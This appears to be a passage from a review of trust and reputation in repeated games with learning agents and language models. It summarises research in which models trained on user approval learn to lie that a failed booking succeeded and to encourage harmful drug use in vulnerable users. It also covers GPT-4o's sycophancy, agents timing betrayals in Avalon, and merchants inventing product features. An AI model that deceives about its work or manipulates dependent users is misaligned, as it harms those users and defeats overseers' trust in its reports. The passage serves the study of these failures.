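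Planning in this model is hard because so many games are possible. With only five sizes of investment and five of repayment, ten rounds can play out in about 17 trillion ways. Hula and colleagues therefore have the players sample possible futures instead of working through them all, which lets them plan up to seven rounds ahead.

In the simulations, level 1 trustees often coax investors, returning more than an equal split to encourage larger investments. Guilty trustees do this to establish cooperation, and pragmatic trustees do it to exploit the investor later. Early generosity is therefore weak evidence of good intentions. A level 0 investor paired with a pragmatic trustee believes almost until the end that the trustee is guilty, while a level 2 investor stays unsure and cuts investments soon after repayments fall.

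Pragmatic trustees who plan only two rounds ahead tend to start exploiting too early, before they have built up much trust. Those who plan seven rounds ahead can keep exploiting for longer, and can even fool a level 2 investor who looks only two rounds ahead. In the two-state model, patience gave the adviser more reason to be honest, but in a short game with a known end, a trustee who looks further ahead may be better at timing the betrayal, as MAX was.

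Hula and colleagues fitted the model to 195 pairs of people. It typically assigned a probability of about 31 per cent to the choice a player made, compared with 20 per cent for a random guess among five options, which leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained. Selfish planning can't be the whole explanation, because many trustees split the money evenly in the last round, when they had nothing more to gain from the investor.

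### Language models as investors

Zhang and colleagues repeated Dezfouli's experiment with four language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3) in place of the human investors. For each model, they recorded 200 games with a random trustee, fitted a new network, and trained MAX and FAIR agents against that network.

MAX earned 377 units from GPT-3.5, over 100 more than it earned from people, because GPT-3.5 kept investing despite low repayments. It earned 205 from Gemini-1.5, which finished with 224. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that MAX occasionally had to make large repayments to keep them investing, and it earned less than they did.

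This caution protected GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 from MAX but also kept them from benefiting from cooperation. When they played with FAIR, they steadily reduced their investments even after moderate repayments, and both sides earned little. Both models could still be manipulated in a version of the two-square task, where an agent raised the share of choices that went to its target from 57 to 93 per cent for GPT-4 and from 62 to 95 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

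These results come from particular models, all now old, and don't generalise well even to their successors. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) found that trust collapsed in the newer GPT models it tested. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), only Claude, in its default mode, sent over 60 per cent of its money at the start of a repeated trust game, as people do. A network fitted to one model's investments may therefore work poorly against the next version.

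### When the investor learns too

MAX had finished learning before it met anyone, and people had only ten rounds to work out what it was doing. In the simulation by Zheng and colleagues, both players keep learning. They use Q-learning, which stores a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ after each possible outcome $s$ of the previous round. This value estimates the long-run reward from the action. After every round, the player updates it by

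$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new outcome, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

When players are patient ($\gamma=0.9$) and forget slowly ($\eta=0.1$), trustees first learn to betray, because betrayal earns more immediately, and investors learn to stop investing. After about 100 rounds, so little is invested that betrayal loses its advantage, and trustees start to choose honesty. Investors then learn to trust trustees whose last choice was honest and refuse those whose last choice was betrayal. This makes honesty profitable, and trust with honest repayment eventually makes up over 60 per cent of play. If players are less patient ($\gamma=0.1$) or forget faster ($\eta=0.9$), trust does not become established.

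Zheng and colleagues also varied how much of the money an honest trustee had to return. Investors must at least break even, so if the money is tripled, the trustee has to return a third or more. Trustees stopped being honest when they had to return over about 80 per cent, and trust was highest when they could keep at least half. Random mistakes reduced trust, much as noise makes it harder to sustain a reputation.

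Like MAX, these trustees care only about their own earnings. They become honest because investors learn to punish betrayal and the game lasts long enough for the punishment to matter. Human behaviour offers some support for this. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes experiments in which experienced players trusted much less when the number of rounds was fixed than when the game was open-ended.

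Recovering from distrust is easier in the simulation than it would be in practice. The trustee chooses between honesty and betrayal in every round, and the investor can respond to that choice even after sending nothing. In an ordinary trust game, an investor who sends nothing doesn't see what the trustee would have done, so an honest trustee can't build a reputation. Play also took about a million rounds to settle, which is far too long for an agent to learn honesty from a person who deals with it a few times a day.

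### Language models trained on users' approval

Developers can train a language model on the ratings its users give, such as a thumbs up or down. This is a problem when users approve of answers that harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the model poorly when it reported the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.

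The agent is rewarded for lying about the ticket because the user rates the conversation before discovering the truth. In terms of the two-state model, the reward includes the gain from betrayal but not the distrust that follows. Even if the user were certain to discover the lie after the rating, that wouldn't deter the agent.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the simulated users in the drug-use setting susceptible to this kind of encouragement. The model's background information described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users while giving the rest appropriate advice. It still learned to target susceptible users when the background information didn't call them gullible. Real users may reveal similar differences. The *International AI Safety Report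 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Such attachment doesn't necessarily make someone reward harmful advice.

Targeted behaviour is hard to detect with general tests. The model that misled 2 per cent of users scored the same as the original on tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved test scores but did little to reduce the harm. When Williams and colleagues removed training conversations that another model judged harmful, the model stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

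These conversations had only one or two turns of training reward. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable. The experiment therefore shows models taking advantage of existing reliance, not building trust to exploit later as MAX did. The users were also simulated, but Williams and colleagues cite a related finding with real people. Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions.

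Deployed systems also provide evidence, though it is less direct. In May 2025, OpenAI explained why an update to GPT-4o had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and down, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This shows that rewarding approval can affect a widely used model, but not that GPT-4o learned to identify dependent users.

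Users' ratings could push other models the same way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users tended to rate conversations with Claude favourably even when these risked undermining their own judgement or control. Rewarding time spent in conversation could cause similar problems. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations went on more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot. This is a correlation, and people already attached to the chatbot may have both sent such messages and talked for longer.

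No planning horizon is safe for every kind of influence, as in Carroll and colleagues' examples. If the reward included what users thought a week later, lying about a ticket would no longer increase it, but a model that could plan over weeks could also learn to act as MAX did.

*MIMESIS* (2026) trains a language-model agent against a frozen model of users, as Dezfouli and colleagues did, and rewards it for performance on the task. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) rewards an assistant for the average rating that a simulated user gives over a conversation. An agent that falsely claims to have booked a ticket would earn nothing if the task reward checks whether the ticket exists, but it could earn the full reward under the average rating unless the simulated user discovers the lie before the conversation ends.

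## Language-model agents with reputations

A language model can change how it treats a partner without further training if its prompt includes a record of earlier rounds. In 2026, several research groups gave language-model agents such records, and some tried to design reputations that would make honesty advantageous.

### Saying one thing and doing another

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately wrote a plan, publicly announced a move, read the others' announcements and then made its actual move. Afterwards, all agents saw everyone's announcements, moves and payoffs. Each then gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short comment, which appeared in its own next planning prompt. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick. The study ran each of the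 126 combinations of game and group 20 times.

In one game, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, and a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Ordering the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and only 1.2 to their share of the bill, so each diner is better off ordering it whatever the others order. If everyone does this, each diner nets 2, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish. In another game, players contribute to a shared pool. Each gets 5 if nobody contributes and 7.5 if everybody contributes everything.

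When all five agents ran on the same model, the first and last rounds looked like this:

| Game and model | Announcements broken | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Diners, GPT | 90% → 92% | 2.00 → 2.00 |
| Diners, Claude | 100% → 21% | 2.00 → 2.00 |
| Diners, Llama | 96% → 98% | 2.96 → 3.00 |
| Shared pool, GPT | 97% → 5% | 5.12 → 5.03 |
| Shared pool, Claude | 100% → 8% | 5.00 → 6.07 |
| Shared pool, Llama | 89% → 90% | 5.99 → 5.21 |

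Greater honesty usually didn't come with greater cooperation. In the dining game, Claude agents became more honest about ordering the expensive dish, while Llama agents kept announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which was dishonest but benefited everyone. In the shared-pool game, GPT agents became honest about contributing almost nothing, and only Claude agents became both more honest and more cooperative.

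In the groups that broke the most announcements, over 90 per cent of the broken announcements contradicted the agent's private plan, which it then carried out. Shi and colleagues call this premeditation, but warn that a written plan may not reflect what the model computes. The planning prompt also had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which suggests to the agent that the two might differ. The prompt included an instruction to maximise the agent's outcome but not the number of rounds, so agents had little basis for weighing a reputation against an immediate gain.

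Payoffs differed widely in mixed groups. A single Llama diner among four GPT diners earned 0.82 per round, while the GPT diners earned 2.37. Among four Claude diners, it earned 0.02 and the Claude diners earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments while the other models treat them as cheap talk. That could explain the results with GPT, which broke 79 per cent of its announcements, but it doesn't fit the results with Claude, which broke only 14 per cent. The payoffs imply that the Claude diners always ordered the expensive dish, usually after announcing it, and that Llama still chose the cheap one about half the time.

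Llama's average trust in these Claude diners nevertheless rose from 2.08 in the early rounds to 3.27 in the late ones. The top score means that an agent "reliably follows through", so an agent can earn a high score by reliably taking advantage of others and announcing it. The planner in BAIT had the same flaw with predictably selfish cars.

### Reputations in a game with changing roles

In the game Avalon, a minority of "evil" players know one another and try to sabotage missions without being identified. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) ran 188 games between agents based on GPT-5.1. During a game, all players could see the discussion, votes and mission results. Afterwards, they learned everyone's role and wrote private notes about each other, which they could read in later games.

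The same five agents played one series of 50 games. Ellawela counted how often their notes described each player with words such as "trustworthy" or "reliable" during the first 20 games. In the remaining 30, the two players described this way most often joined 150 approved mission teams between them, 46 per cent more than the 103 joined by the two described this way least often. The difference was 38 per cent after excluding the times when players chose themselves.

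This is a correlation across four players in one series. The players kept the same names throughout, so some of the gap could come from a preference for certain names. Luck in role assignment could also matter, because a player assigned a good role more often would give the others less reason to leave them out.

The game also draws new roles at random each time, so a player who was good in one game is no more likely to be good in the next. This is like Wolitzky's model when the firm's type changes every period. Notes could still help if they described how a player behaves in each role. Bob's fellow players called him "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. But they already knew his role when they wrote it, so the word may reflect his role more than anything they noticed during play. Some agents recognized that past games could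 mislead them. In game 35, Bob warned that relying on past games could be "a trap" if a trusted player was now evil.

Memory may have helped the good players somewhat. In matched sets of 60 games, the evil team won 40 with memory and 48 without it, but this difference could be due to chance.

Agents that reasoned for longer were better at timing a betrayal. In 9 of 12 games with medium or high reasoning effort, evil players let early missions succeed and sabotaged later ones. They did so in none of the 6 comparable low-effort games, and in 27 of 76 other low-effort games with five players. Hula and colleagues' trustees who planned further ahead also exploited investors more effectively. Ellawela's prompt told evil players to deceive the others while appearing trustworthy, so the result is evidence that these agents can deceive, but not that they would do so uninstructed.

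### Gossip

A reputation can also spread to agents who have never dealt with its owner. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this with a donation game in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*. In each round, a donor can pay a cost $c$ to give a recipient a larger benefit $b$. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can never repay the donor. Only the two of them see what the donor does, but the recipient can then post a public message about it in one of five graded tones.

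Agents alternate between giving and receiving. If an agent gets help only as long as it has always helped others, then always helping is worth

$$-c+\gamma b-\gamma^2c+\gamma^3b-\dots=\frac{\gamma b-c}{1-\gamma^2},$$

which is at least zero when the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least $c/b$. If helping costs 1 and is worth 5 to the recipient, 0.2 is enough. Without gossip, a donor who refuses loses nothing later, so a selfish agent never helps. The same is true if everyone knows which round is the last.

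In open-ended games without gossip, where helping couldn't benefit the helper, GPT-4o Mini still helped 36 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat and Llama 4 Maverick never did. Across eight models, gossip made agents more cooperative, and they gradually shut out persistent defectors. Reasoning models tended to help only when their reputation made it worthwhile, whereas chat models often helped regardless.

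The rules allow false gossip. A recipient who will never meet the donor again gains nothing directly from an accurate report, and everyone refusing to donate remains an equilibrium if everyone ignores the messages. Zhu and colleagues found that their agents could filter out some false gossip by comparing it with their own experience. A simple good-or-bad signal could not fully replace messages written in words.

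### When more information means less cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares reputation with other ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, plus Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a shared-pool game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. The researchers ran every combination three times, producing over 50,000 decisions.

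A score of 0 means the payoff from universal defection, and 1 the payoff from full cooperation. The last column gives the score after a simulation in which models that earn more become more common:

| Mechanism | What it adds | Score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | New partners, whose past partners' records are also visible | 0.23 | not calculated |
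| Reputation, shorter record | New partners, with only their own past games visible | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | The same partner each round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | A mediator that players can let choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Binding payments that depend on players' moves | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Mediators and contracts did best, but neither requires agents to trust each other. A mediator can promise to cooperate only if everyone hands over their decision to it, and a contract can make defection unprofitable. The agents proposed and voted on these arrangements themselves.

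The average score was higher with the shorter record, even though the fuller one should help in theory. If a player refuses to cooperate with a known cheat, the shorter record shows the refusal but not what the cheat had done before, so a justified punishment looks like cheating. Tewolde and colleagues also varied how many past rounds the records covered in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation was highest with two rounds, although it was slightly higher with four than with three. They suggest that language models may handle long histories badly.

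The averages combine very different scores from individual games. With the shorter record, the score works out at 0.67 in the trust game, 0.41 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.17 in the shared-pool game and 0.04 in the traveller's dilemma. The trust game's high score may be partly due to its design. The investor has already handed over \$1 and decides whether to add \$4, while the trustee decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds. The trustee's choice is therefore recorded even if the investor doesn't add the \$4. This lets an honest trustee build a reputation among investors who doubt it, which was impossible when doubtful investors sent nothing.

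A good record also helped the models less than it should have. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had just defected, but they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Since nobody had a record in the first round, this may only mean that cooperation declined over time.

### Penalising lies that the platform can't see

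Every record of a move in these games was accurate, but an online marketplace usually doesn't know whether a seller has told the truth. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates markets in which 30 language-model merchants write product listings and can invent attractive features. Even when the merchants were told to be honest, 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added under competitive pressure were false.

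The platform sees only the share of buyers who complain, $D$. If $H$ is the harm from false claims, then

$$D=p_{\text{det}}(r)\,H+p_{\text{false}}(1-H)+\text{noise}.$$

Misled buyers complain with probability $p_{\text{det}}$, and satisfied buyers complain by mistake with probability $p_{\text{false}}$. Buyers check trusted sellers less, so $p_{\text{det}}$ falls as the seller's reputation $r$ rises. Reputation runs from 0 to 1, appears to the merchant as a star rating and affects later sales. After each round, the platform updates it by

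$$r_{\text{new}}=r+\rho(1-r)-P,$$

where $\rho$ is the rate at which reputation recovers and $P$ is the penalty.

The simplest penalty is proportional to complaints, $P=cD$. But an honest seller still gets complaints at the rate $p_{\text{false}}$, so its reputation settles at $1-c\,p_{\text{false}}/\rho$ instead of 1. A penalty large enough to deter liars therefore hurts honest sellers too. The penalty is also smaller for the most trusted liars, because their victims complain less.

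Yang and colleagues' penalty corrects both problems:

$$P=c\,(1+\lambda r)\max(0,\,D-\tau).$$

The platform ignores complaint rates up to a threshold $\tau$, which it sets slightly above the rate among the sellers with the fewest complaints. In the simulation, $\tau$ is about 7.5 per cent, so a seller with a 5 per cent complaint rate receives no penalty. The factor $1+\lambda r$ raises the penalty for trusted sellers. With $\lambda=3.6$, the penalty for the same complaints is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. The platform can't estimate $\lambda$ from complaints alone because it never learns which buyers were misled, so the designers have to assume how much scrutiny falls as reputation rises.

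Honest sellers kept all of their sales under this penalty, 96 per cent under a Beta reputation rule, and 91 per cent under a strong proportional penalty. The Beta rule is related to Guo and Yang's trust model, and both average a seller's whole history.

The design assumes that merchants respond to lost sales, but the penalty alone barely changed how much these merchants lied. They became more honest only when Yang and colleagues used a note to ask them, after any round in which their reputation had fallen, to reconsider what might have caused the loss. When the note stayed in the merchant's memory, the share of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without memory, merchants resumed lying once their reputation recovered.

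Yang and colleagues found that a neutral note of the same length, shown at the same times, had almost no effect with or without the penalty, so extra text alone doesn't explain the reflection note's effect. They conclude that merchants became honest out of self-interest. But they also report that showing the reflection note every round made merchants honest even when lying carried no penalty. The note's wording alone can therefore produce honesty, and the experiment doesn't establish how much the lost sales add. The note is also part of the merchant's own software, so a seller who profits from lying could leave it out.

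The merchants were also poor at exploiting the penalty. A perfectly rational liar would invent just enough features to keep complaints at the threshold, which would cause little harm (0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1). When told to do this, the language models invented too many, 47 to 77 per cent of the features they added, and lost their reputations. A more capable model might do better, but the threshold would still limit the harm it could cause without a penalty.

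### When checking is worth the cost

A platform can't rely on complaints if users stop checking. The model by Bashir and colleagues includes users who always adopt an AI system, users who never do, and users who check it every round and leave if it is unsafe. Another group checks every round until it has seen enough safe rounds, then checks only occasionally. The last group does the reverse after repeated unsafe rounds. Developers are either always safe or always unsafe.

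Let $b$ be a developer's revenue per round, $c$ the extra cost of safety, $v$ the fine for an unsafe system and $r$ the number of rounds. A safe developer earns $b-c$ per round from any user who adopts. An unsafe one earns $b-v$ from a user who never checks, but only $(b-v)/r$ from one who checks and leaves. If every user starts by adopting, the paper's payoffs imply that safety is more profitable when the share of users who check exceeds

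$$\frac{c-v}{(b-v)(1-1/r)}.$$

With invented values of $b=4$, $c=1$, $v=0.5$ and ten rounds, the threshold is 16 per cent. If the fine exceeds the cost of safety, the threshold is negative, and safety is the more profitable choice even if nobody checks.

Even with a large fine, checking still matters because some users may refuse to adopt the system. A safe developer pays for safety whether or not anyone uses the system, while an unsafe developer without users pays neither that cost nor the fine. If users never check, a fine of 1.5 makes safety worthwhile for the developer only when at least two thirds of them adopt. If they do check, 27 per cent is enough.

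Suppose a user gains 1 per round from a safe system, loses 1 per round from an unsafe one, and loses $\epsilon$ per check. Over ten rounds, checking every time beats blind trust only if $\epsilon$ is less than 0.9 times the share of developers who are unsafe. That threshold is 0.45 if half of developers are unsafe, but only 0.009 if one in a hundred is. As the share of unsafe developers falls, users have less reason to check. If the fine is below the cost of safety, developers then have a reason to become unsafe again.

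Checks that lower a user's payoff only slightly also make it easier to start using a system. With the same values, adopting a system without checking benefits users only if more than half of developers are safe. If checking lowers the payoff by 0.1 per round, users gain from trying a system when at least 18 per cent of developers are safe. If it lowers the payoff by 0.3, the threshold is 36 per cent. Users can reduce this loss by checking less often after a few good rounds. If they check the first three rounds and then one round in ten, checking a safe system lowers their payoff by 37 per cent as much as constant checking would.

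Bashir and colleagues analysed populations that copy successful strategies and agents that learn by trial and error. They found three lasting outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody adopts, unsafe systems that most people adopt, and safe systems that most people adopt. No developer in their model can behave well for three rounds and then become unsafe. This excludes the adviser from the two-state model who waits until the client stops checking, so their model probably overstates the safety of occasional checks.

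### Where the hidden state is

Unlike the people in the robotics studies, language-model agents often keep their trust in text that researchers can read, so these settings hide other things:

| Setting | What carries over | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Scores and comments in each agent's prompt | What others will do next |
| Ellawela | Private notes on each player | Current roles |
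| Zhu and colleagues | Public gossip and each agent's own experience | Whether the gossip is true |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Records of recent moves | What the model concludes from them |
| Yang and colleagues | A public star rating | Which claims are false |
| Bashir and colleagues | A count of safe or unsafe rounds | Whether a developer is safe, until a user checks |

A readable score may not drive an agent's behaviour. An agent could write "trust 2/5" and then ignore it, or respond to details of the history that the score leaves out. Changing the text while keeping everything else the same would test this. The marketplace experiment comes closest to such a test, because merchants stayed honest when the reflection note remained in their memory and relapsed when it didn't. Shi and colleagues never removed or altered their trust scores, so a score that rises as an agent becomes more honest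 may describe the change without causing it.

*CoopEval* gives agents the raw record and leaves any summary to the model. Any trust state would be in the model's internal activity, much as the simulated investor of Dezfouli and colleagues summarised a game in three numbers. The model's stated reasons are only indirect evidence of that state.

### Future payoffs, human text or the prompt?

The best evidence that language models respond to future payoffs comes from comparing the same game with and without future rounds. Most models in *CoopEval* nearly always defected in single-round games but cooperated much more in repeated ones. The prompts labelled the moves "A0" and "A1" and told agents to maximise their own points, so a general tendency to be nice is an unlikely explanation. Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models also changed their behaviour when reputation began to matter.

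Tewolde and colleagues tested this further by varying the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma from 0.7 to 0.9. With a fixed partner, it made little difference. A rational player would cooperate across this whole range, because defection gains 1 point now but loses 1 point in every later round, which makes cooperation the better choice at any chance above 0.5. A value below 0.5 would have been a better test. With changing partners and the shorter record, the average payoff (1 for universal defection, 2 for full cooperation) fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose, which concern for future payoffs can't explain.

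Imitation of human text is harder to rule out. A famous table of payoffs is still recognisable when the names of the moves are hidden. The models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is partly because the game appears so often in training data. A model trained on text saying that cooperation succeeds in repeated games would behave much like one that worked it out. The models' explanations mostly mention their own payoff and equilibrium play, but such explanations are also common in writing about game theory. GPT-4o cooperated about half of the time in most of the single-round games, sometimes after identifying defection as the better move. Its stated reason was to "stay unpredictable".

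The effects of prompts varied between models. In the marketplace, warning merchants that lying would damage their reputation cut the rate of invented features to 48 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 43 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the rate stayed at 81 per cent for Gemma 3 and 72 per cent for Llama 3.3.
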